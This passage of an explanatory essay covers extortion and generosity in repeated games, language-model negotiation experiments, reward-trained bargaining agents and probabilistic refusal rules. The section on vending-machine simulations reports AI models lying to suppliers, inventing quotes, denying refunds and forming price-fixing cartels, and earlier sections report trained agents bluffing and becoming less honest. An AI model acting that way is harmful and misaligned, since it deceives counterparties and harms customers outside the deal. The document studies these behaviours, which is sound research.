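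A version of the break-even rule also applies to extortion. If X plays tit-for-tat, it can score 3 with any partner willing to cooperate. If X instead extorts with a multiple of 3, it scores 3.73 with a partner who yields and 1 with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. Extortion therefore scores higher than tit-for-tat only if more than 73% of partners yield.

### Extortioners and generous players in a population

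Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, the only score that satisfies both is 1 each. The hard agents that demanded 70 had the same problem.

Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies generosity, the mirror image of extortion. A generous player ensures that either both players average 3 or its own score falls further below 3 than its partner's does. The table shows what happens when an extortioner whose multiple is 3 meets a generous player who accepts one and a half times its partner's shortfall.

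| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner scores | 1 | 1.86 |
| A generous player scores | 1.29 | 3 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner scores 1.86 and the generous player 1.29. But against either kind of opponent, a generous player scores more than an extortioner would, so in a large population generous players earn more whatever the mix of the two. If the population is just one of each, they play only each other, and the extortioner earns more.

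Stewart and Plotkin proved a more general version of this for populations in which players tend to copy whoever scores better. In their simulations of 100 players, populations that started out extortionate became generous. Extortion did well only in very small populations. The most durable strategies were generous within limits. In a large population, they let their own shortfall reach just under twice their partner's, so defecting could still lower the defector's own score.

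A generous player can also give an opponent who learns a reason to stop extorting. Against the generous player in the table, an extortioner scores 1.86 with a multiple of 3, 2.20 with a multiple of 1.5, and 3 if it stops extorting. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies as a response to extortion.

Buyers and suppliers may be more vulnerable to extortion than these results suggest. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does not last within one population but does much better when the two players come from separate populations. An extortionate purchasing agent meets only suppliers, so its payoff is never reduced by meeting other extortionate buyers. Extortioners also do better when they change their strategies more slowly than their partners do. A large buyer that revises its agent once a year could have that advantage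 over suppliers who must adapt to keep its business.

### People punish extortion at their own expense

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested two extortionate and two generous computer programs on 60 biology students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of the programs and earned €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing per round, in place of payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers didn't tell the students that they were playing a program or how many rounds there would be.

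Students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever of the four programs they faced. They cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

| Program | Earned per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (multiple of 3) | €0.192 |
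| Mild extortion (multiple of 1.5) | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The extortioners earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner made about half of the €0.373 a round it would have made with a fully cooperative partner.

When students cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents a round and it lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some students may also not have worked out what paid best, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

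People may resist less when they know that their opponent is a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew they were playing against a machine and played for longer, and extortion earned more than generosity. Over half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the score for mutual cooperation. These conditions are closer to those of a supplier who deals with a purchasing agent for years and knows it is a machine. The two experiments differed in both length and what participants knew, so it is unclear which mattered more.

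Power also makes extortion easier. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which one player in each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 extorted their partners. These 13 earned an average of 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't extort, while their partners earned 16.1. A small supplier facing Walmart's agent is in much the same position as those partners.

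Without such an advantage, extortion between people tends to fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try it but succeed only in games where giving in can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners earned less than generous players unless the researchers added a €10 bonus for being more competitive. A firm that pays its negotiators for beating the other side might create the same incentive by accident.

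### Language models in the repeated dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Most began with 24 agents, two of each type. After each phase, the number of copies of each type rose or fell depending on how well it had scored. Each model's prompt included the probability that the match would end after any given round.

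Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less as the chance of ending rose. It cooperated in 85% of moves when that chance was 10%, in 77% when it was 25%, and in only 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of moves at the same three levels. At the 75% level, another round was only 25% likely, well below the 50% at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. The number of Gemini agents grew from 2 to 16 out of 24, while the OpenAI agents were gone by the third phase.

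Being cooperative did not hurt OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in long matches. When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two. Right after an opponent exploited them, Gemini cooperated again 3% of the time and GPT-4o mini 16%.

OpenAI's elimination makes the difference in scores look larger than it was. In the short matches, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but the tournament's rules magnified such differences from one phase to the next. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

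Among newer models, the two companies have partly swapped places. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The table covers the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
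| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

A firm that upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would have replaced a fairly cooperative agent with one that almost always defects. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that Chinese models differ by laboratory too.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated far more in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer matches than in Affonso's games, where they faced different opponents and knew exactly when play would end. Affonso's largest models played only against fixed strategies, once in each setting, while the smaller ones also played one another. Different opponents could therefore explain some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, since Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent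 had cooperated and GPT-5 Nano only 2%.

Models with similar overall cooperation rates can behave very differently at the end of a relationship. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. For a buyer whose contract is about to expire, an agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro would be riskier than one that behaves like Claude Opus 4.6.

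Some models forgive too little. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single defection, even if its opponent went back to cooperating. Such a model would do badly wherever mistakes happen. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem in Affonso's games. It cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so an opponent could profit by defecting.

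A principal may also prefer to fix a policy in advance instead of letting the model choose each move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four newer models from three companies wrote complete strategies, which then ran as ordinary programs. The strategies leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

How often a model cooperates in the dilemma is a poor guide to how hard it bargains. Affonso's games included a repeated Nash demand game in which both players could see the full history. The models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and Affonso found no link between these demands and how often the models cooperated. The two may still be partly related, since Anthropic's models cooperated a lot and demanded only 32% to 41%. If two players each demand 41 out of 100, 18 goes unclaimed, so modest demands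 can waste value even when both sides are cooperative.

By a rough calculation, an agent that responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as Claude Opus 4.6 would earn 1.10 a round against an extortioner with a multiple of 3, and the extortioner would earn 1.29. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving in Payne and Alloui-Cros's final tournament, which consisted mostly of language models. By the same calculation, an agent with its response rates from that tournament would earn 1.38 and the extortioner 2.15. The extortioner would do better against both agents by always cooperating, earning 2.78 against the first and 2.96 against the second.

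This protection lasts only as long as the agent's habits stay fixed. If its principal kept revising the prompt to raise the agent's score against the extortioner, the agent would become the kind of partner Press and Dyson described. Each revision that raised the agent's score would raise the extortioner's by three times as much.

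## Training agents to maximise their own payoff

Reinforcement learning automates the slow work of repeatedly revising a prompt to raise an agent's score. The agent plays thousands of negotiations, and training makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. If the reward is the agent's own result, nobody has to choose a hard or soft style for it. The agent learns whatever worked best against its training partner, which may not work best against others.

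### Greedy with machines, deadlocked with people

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Deal or No Deal*. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person's private values for the whole set added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate these people. Then they had a second copy practise against the first and rewarded the second for the points it scored. They kept the first copy fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned.

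The researchers also had the agent plan ahead. Before each turn, it simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages, then sent the one with the highest expected score.

| Agent | Points against the imitation model | Deals | Points against people | Points per closed deal with people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
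| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the trained agents got better terms without losing any deals. Repeatedly rephrasing the same demand worked much better on the imitation model than on people, many of whom accepted zero points rather than give in.

In negotiations with people, the agent that combined training and planning earned 8.0 points per closed deal, compared with 6.2 for imitation alone. To break even, it had to close at least 77.5% as many deals as the imitation-only agent, but it closed 74.8% as many. Counting negotiations that ended without a deal, it outscored the people it faced by 4.6 points to 4.2, but both sides earned less than when the agent only imitated people. The agent that used planning alone closed comfortably more deals than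 it needed to break even.

The agents also learned to bluff without being programmed to. Some showed interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "compromise" by giving it up later.

### What the practice partner teaches

Reinforcement learning finds, by trial and error, the demand that earns the most given how often the partner refuses. An agent trained with the camera buyers whose thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 100 would learn to demand 50. If it trained instead with a partner that accepted anything up to 90, it would learn to demand 90, and would then earn 9 per negotiation on average with those camera buyers instead of 25.

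Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that the earlier experiment went wrong because a model that imitated people accepted almost anything. About 80% of the human conversations it imitated had ended in a deal. The researchers used the same task to train six agents, varying both the reward and the practice partner. A "selfish" agent's reward was its own points. A "fair" agent's reward was its own points minus three quarters of the difference between the two scores, so an 8–4 split in its favour was worth 5. Negotiations that reached 20 messages counted as failures. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people.

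| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |

The selfish agent that had practised with another selfish agent lost half as many deals as the one that had practised with the imitation model. Its practice partner was uncompromising, so it often got nothing and learned to concede in time. It also found better trades, and its negotiations produced the highest combined score of the six.

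The six agents' own points did not differ significantly, although Chawla and colleagues call this agent superior. Its restraint mainly benefited the people it bargained with. The experiment doesn't show that any of these agents was the best choice for a principal who cares only about points.

The greediest bargainer was the one that had trained with a fair agent. The fair agents preferred even deals but accepted lopsided ones, so selfish agents could exploit them. An agent learns restraint only from a partner that refuses bad offers, as the firm agents in Ellingsen's model did. The freight-market agent that trained without rivals had similarly never lost a shipper to a cheaper carrier.

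Chawla and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, having the agent practise with many kinds of partner, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing.

### Language models trained for profit

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed a language model bargaining greedily and with restraint at different stages of a single training run. The model, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, acted as the buyer and bargained over Amazon products with a seller that could walk away and never sold below cost. Its reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it made no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

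At first the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training its opening offers fell sharply, and between rounds 12 and 20 the seller kept walking away. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little and the deal rate recovered. After round 30 it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still closed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to persuasion. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product, opened at $10 and closed at $30, after claiming that it could "go no higher".

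After training, the buyer closed 92% of its deals and claimed 84% of the surplus in them. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model in general, closed as many deals as a buyer but claimed only 44%. Against a GPT-5.4 seller it had never faced, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of deals and scored 0.408, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4% and scored 0.182. Liu and colleagues report these two scores both for all negotiations and for closed deals, which can't both be right. But even if the scores cover only closed deals, the trained buyer's harder line earned more overall, about 0.31 per negotiation compared with about 0.17 for GPT-5.4.

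Training an agent to maximise its own payoff can also make it less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on its own profit. Another language model rated honesty about reservation values from 0 to 4. Training the seller cut its rating by up to 0.72, although the reward had no term for lying. With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation value, so buyers lost money on average by agreeing.

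Messages mattered more to the trained buyer than to the trained seller. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let the agents exchange only prices, the buyer's gain from training almost disappeared, which fits Liu and colleagues' account of persuasion. The trained seller still got high prices, but in one setting its agreement rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

In another version, one model trained by playing both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer deals closed, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus compared with untrained copies.

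Rewarding an agent for its own result can make it more accommodating. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, then used reinforcement learning as they bargained with GPT-4.1. Imitation made the larger Qwen model a hard-line seller that closed only 49% of its deals with GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99%, but brought its share of the surplus back to about 40%, its level before any training.

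Bergemann and colleagues see this as a flaw in the reward, which gave no surplus points for sensibly walking away or for accepting a loss. But closing more deals was the better strategy for this seller, which earned about 40% of the surplus per negotiation after reinforcement learning. To match that while closing 49% of deals, it would have needed to claim 81% of the surplus in each, and the imitation-trained sellers claimed 51% to 68%.

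After reinforcement learning, the smaller model's buyer still closed about 70% of its deals with GPT-4.1, but its share of the surplus fell from 41% to 20%. This result is harder to explain, because a reward for surplus should have discouraged it. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 reward points were for valid messages and consistent offers, which may have outweighed the incentive to bargain well.

The Yale comparison of 15,000 negotiations mentioned earlier, from the same paper, shows that an agent can open hard and still close most of its deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice. It then conceded faster than the others. It claimed 77% of the surplus and reached agreement in 96% of its negotiations, the best result on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, had both the smallest share (24%) and the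 lowest agreement rate (86%).

### How two learners become greedy

An agent that learns against a partner whose strategy is fixed can discover that it loses deals by being too greedy. When both agents learn at the same time in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, each can make the other greedier.

Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time, whatever the other did before. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns 3 on average (half the time 5, half the time 1), and cooperating earns 1.5. Training therefore makes both defect more. Once they cooperate only 10% of the time, defecting earns 1.4 and cooperating 0.3, so training still favours defection. Their average score has by then fallen from 2.25 to 1.29, and it ends at 1, when both always defect.

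Retaliation could stop the slide into defection, but only if it is already strong. If each round counts 10% less than the one before and the partner cooperates half the time overall, the partner must be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, or defecting still earns more. Ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to strengthen that response, because it treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. It favours whichever move earned more against the partner's past behaviour and ignores how the partner will change as a result.

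Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found this drift in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained against themselves. The models played three games of ten rounds each, including a disguised prisoner's dilemma, and in every game all of them ended up earning what two greedy players earn.

The game closest to a negotiation was Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. Both hands then become public, so each agent can tell whether the other lied before the next round.

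When two honest agents always give the coins to whichever of them values them more, each averages 50 points a round. When both always claim all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the second outcome, with agents telling the truth about their hands but still claiming all the coins.

### Rewarding a partner for good treatment

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that take the partner's learning into account. An early version, LOLA (2018), calculated how an agent's moves would change what its partner learned, and agents trained this way learned to play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used on large language models.

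Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way. A move's advantage is how much better a player does after it than the player would do on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*(own). Advantage alignment uses

*A*(own) + *β* × *γ* × *A*(partner) × *past*.

Here *A*(partner) is the partner's advantage from the same round, and *past* is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, and *β* sets the weight of the extra term. If *β* is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

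Suppose cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, with *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.9. If the only earlier round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, *past* is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so training strengthens cooperation despite the agent's loss. If the earlier round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the total is −3.43 and training discourages cooperation.

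The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to hurt those who haven't. This makes treating the agent well the best move for partners, who the method assumes tend to choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Nobody has to program tit-for-tat or decide in advance what counts as a defection.

Piche and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also practised against older versions of itself. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperative" agents trained to maximise the sum of both players' points, and the "reciprocal" agents trained with advantage alignment.

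| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the joint score cooperated almost perfectly but had no defence against greedy opponents. The reciprocal agents gave up some of the joint gain, but against greedy opponents they earned only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have. These averages imply that, in a population of only greedy and reciprocal agents, the reciprocal ones earn more once about one agent in ten is reciprocal. The reciprocal agents also took more than their share from unconditional cooperators.

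Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. A designer could test the finished agents and discard the failures, but success may also depend on the model. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, the agents in all three runs ended up producing malformed text.

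The harder test was an opponent that could keep learning how to beat a fixed agent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to think only briefly, a learner trained for its own payoff began to win after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to insist that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Against a fixed reciprocal agent, the same kind of learner could not gain by being greedy and ended up cooperating. As in Press and Dyson's extortion, the fixed strategy steers a partner that pursues its own score, but here it steers the partner towards an outcome that is good for both.

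In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained with a shaping method other than advantage alignment steered some partners into cooperation and others into being exploited. Advantage alignment also requires both players' rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't need them. That is easy when one laboratory trains both sides, but a real supplier would not share its profit figures.

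### Released models told to make money

Most firms will tell a released model to earn as much as possible rather than train their own negotiator. Andon Labs tests how models behave under that instruction by giving them a simulated vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (2025) originally tested whether an agent could stay coherent over a long task. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

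Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers. Claude World reports that it told one supplier it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it was also buying from competitors, and got a 40% price cut as a result. The model also refused customers refunds for faulty products and counted the hundreds of dollars it saved as a success. Futurism reports that in the Arena the model steered rivals to expensive suppliers, sold them chocolate at a markup when they ran short and organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

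This model cooperated most in Affonso's comparison of models playing the prisoner's dilemma. The two results are compatible because a cartel is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense. An agent that cooperates readily with other agents isn't necessarily good for people outside the deal.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels and less deception than in earlier versions, but also lower earnings. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which invented a competing quote to get a better price from a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It was the only one of three models in its Arena match to start a price-fixing scheme, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

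A match in July 2026 showed how fragile such cartels can be. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three competitors sell drinks, which cost them $1.50, for at least $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account quoted by Reece (2026). If every customer chose the cheapest machine, a seller with a third of the sales would nearly triple its profit this way, making 64 cents on every sale instead of 65 cents on a third of them, but only until the others responded.

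TechFeed reports that Sol won that match with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 over five runs when it ran a machine without rivals, which was the highest average on the leaderboard at the time.

None of this establishes that deception increases earnings. Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned less, but it also did worse on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2, so it may have been less capable at these tasks. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a counterexample from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the comparison. He pointed out that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. *AutoVend* (2026), which proposes a more detailed vending test, argues more generally that it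 is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded.

The simulation is better evidence of what models will try than of how much those tactics would earn in a real market. A real supplier could check its order book, a customer could dispute a charge, and a regulator could prosecute a cartel. An agent scored only on its bank balance has little reason to avoid these risks unless they can lower that balance in the simulation. To measure how much the lies earned, Andon Labs would need to run the same model under the same conditions, with and without a rule against lying, and compare the balances.

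## Refusing unfair offers with a set probability

Agents that learn from experience stop making greedy demands only if their partners refuse. But an agent that refuses everything below an even split also loses deals with counterparts who honestly disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, suggested that an agent could instead accept an unfair deal, provided the other side ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it.

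### The rule

In Yudkowsky's example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Both score 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. The first program treats 12 each as fair, while the second treats 13 for itself and 11 for the first as fair. If the first program accepted 11, other programs would have a reason to adopt the second's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggested that the first program could instead agree to a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to the second. Both would do better than 8, but the second would do worse than the 12 it could have had by always cooperating.

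A price negotiation doesn't normally allow such a deal, because every price in the bargaining zone divides the whole surplus. A commenter on the post suggested using chance instead. The first program could accept the 11–13 deal 80% of the time and otherwise fall back on 8 each. The second program's expected payoff would then be 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from a fair deal. Someone replied that this was "exploitable", since the second program loses nothing by making the unfair offer. Yudkowsky's later version, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes, fixes this by accepting such offers slightly less often.

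Suppose a proposer makes one final offer. Let *F* be the proposer's fair share of the surplus, *K* the share it wants to keep, and *p* the probability that the responder accepts. A refusal leaves both sides with nothing, so the proposer expects *p* × *K*. It expects less than its fair share if

*p* < *F* / *K*.

The same formula applies to the prisoner's dilemma. The second program's fair gain over the fallback of 8 is 4, and it demands a gain of 5, so the limit is 4/5, or 80%.

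The responder is using the break-even rule against the hard-liner, by keeping its agreement rate just too low for the better terms to pay. With a fair share of 50, the policy could look like this:

| Proposer keeps | Limit on acceptance | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 90.9% | 90% | 49.5 | 40.5 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 70% | 49 | 21 |
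| 90 | 55.6% | 54% | 48.6 | 5.4 |

A proposer who tries to keep 70 can expect 49 on average, slightly less than from an even split. One who sincerely believes that 55 is fair can expect 49.5, because nine out of ten of these deals still close. The disagreement loses a tenth of the surplus on average, whereas always refusing such offers would lose all of it.

The margin below the limit can be small, but not zero. At exactly the limit, the proposer earns the same whether it is fair or greedy. Another commenter pointed out that some agents, which they called "pirates", might break such ties by choosing whatever hurts the other side most. With even a tiny margin, being greedy earns the proposer less than being fair, so a pirate has a reason to be fair.

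Resisting exploitation seems to require some waste. *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, mentions a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both always be efficient and give agents no reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky's rule gives up some efficiency to keep the incentives right.

### Greedy responders

A responder could also try to use chance to get more than half. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of its share. The proposer's best reply would be to offer two thirds, which the responder would accept only 44% of the time. On average, the responder would get about 30% of the total and the proposer about 15%, so both would do worse than with an even split.

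Refusing anything below 70 would work better against a proposer who takes the best deal available. But the proposer can use the same formula to protect itself. If it offers 70 slightly less than 5/7 of the time and 50 otherwise, this responder can expect just under 50 on average. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a robot that rejects anything below $9 out of $10, to which a proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time.

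The formula protects whatever share an agent considers fair, even an absurd one, so two agents that each think they deserve 90 would rarely agree. The wiki page suggests the even split as a natural point of agreement, but says that nobody has formally derived this solution from a theory of rational choice.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a more general mathematical version of Yudkowsky's idea. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

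### Why the proposer has to expect a refusal

A responder who is offered 30 gets 30 by accepting but expects only 21 by following the rule. The policy can benefit the responder only by changing what proposers offer, so, like any commitment, it doesn't help if proposers don't know about it.

Suppose every proposer would offer 30 to a responder known to accept anything. A responder that refuses unfair offers with a set probability gets 50 from proposers who know its rule and adjust, and an average of 21 from the rest. It does better than accepting everything if more than 31% of proposers adjust. A responder that always refuses unfair offers gets 50 or nothing, so it needs more than 60% of them to adjust. Random refusal is therefore a less risky way to be firm, especially with strangers, who are less likely to know the responder's rule.

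*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real attempt at such a policy. An employee at a financial technology company told their boss in advance how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed.

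The employee had offered a way to verify the random number, but the boss thought it unnecessary and never saw the roll. Strangers would have more reason to insist on verification, because a responder could announce the policy and then secretly accept every offer to avoid losing deals. A commenter warned that in most workplaces, announcing the policy could itself damage trust, since colleagues might see it as a trick.

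A proposer might also say that it fixed its offer before it heard about the policy. The responder should still use the same probabilities, or every proposer would have a reason to commit early and say so. But if the proposer really can't change its offer, the responder risks losing the deal with no chance of getting a better offer from that proposer.

People still disagree about how well the proposer must predict the responder. In *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), one participant argues that a responder who refuses $2 simply loses $2 if the proposer couldn't foresee the refusal. Another replies that the prediction doesn't need to be perfect, especially if the game repeats.

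The small margin is a weakness when proposers can't tell responders apart. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 30 with a probability of 70%, but some softer ones accept it with a probability of 90%. A proposer who keeps 70 expects 49 from the first kind and 63 from the second. *Ultimatum Game* calculates that the greedy offer earns more than an even split on average once more than one responder in 14 is soft.

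Firmer responders can compensate for those who accept every offer by refusing more often. If a fifth of responders accept every offer, the others have to accept less than about 67% of the time. If more than five in seven do, the rest can't make keeping 70 unprofitable, even by always refusing.

### When the proposer can try again

The calculation also assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. If the proposer can ask to keep 70 and then fall back on an even split, it expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64. As long as the second offer carries no penalty, any positive acceptance probability makes asking for 70 first better than offering an even split immediately, because the proposer gets 50 at worst and sometimes 70.

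Delay helps the responder a little. If waiting for the second offer reduces the deal's value by a tenth, the responder can deter the greedy opening by accepting it less than 20% of the time. An agent that haggles over many rounds would do better to save the rule for an offer it has reason to believe is final. It must also be able to leave the negotiation, which Liang and Xu's agents could not do.

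Other buyers can have the same effect as a second offer. Yudkowsky noted that an agent has to account for the other side's alternatives. A camera seller who can make the same demand of another buyer tomorrow loses only a day when the first buyer refuses. *F* and *K* therefore have to be gains over the seller's outside option, which includes the chance of finding another buyer.

### When the surplus is uncertain

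The responder usually has to estimate that outside option, and a mistake can reverse the incentives. Suppose a buyer who follows the probabilities in the table would pay 200 for the camera. The buyer believes the seller would accept as little as 100, so a price of 150 looks fair, but the seller would actually accept no less than 120.

| Price | Buyer accepts | Seller's true gain from a sale | Seller expects |
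|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 170 | 70% | 50 | 35 |
| 190 | 54% | 70 | 37.8 |

This seller earns more by making a more extreme demand, even though the true even split is a price of 160. To deter a demand of 170, the buyer would have to accept it less than 60% of the time. A cautious buyer can build in a wider margin, but it then loses more deals if its original estimate was right.

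The opposite mistake, overestimating the seller's costs, gives the seller a reason to lie. If a seller that would accept 100 convinces the buyer that it needs 140, an even split of the apparent surplus gives a price of 170. The buyer accepts every time because the offer looks fair, and the seller gets 70 of the true surplus of 100. The buyer therefore needs good information about costs as much as a willingness to refuse.

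### Agents with different standards of fairness

Even agents that know each other's payoffs can disagree about what is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had separately learned to cooperate, as two firms' agents might.

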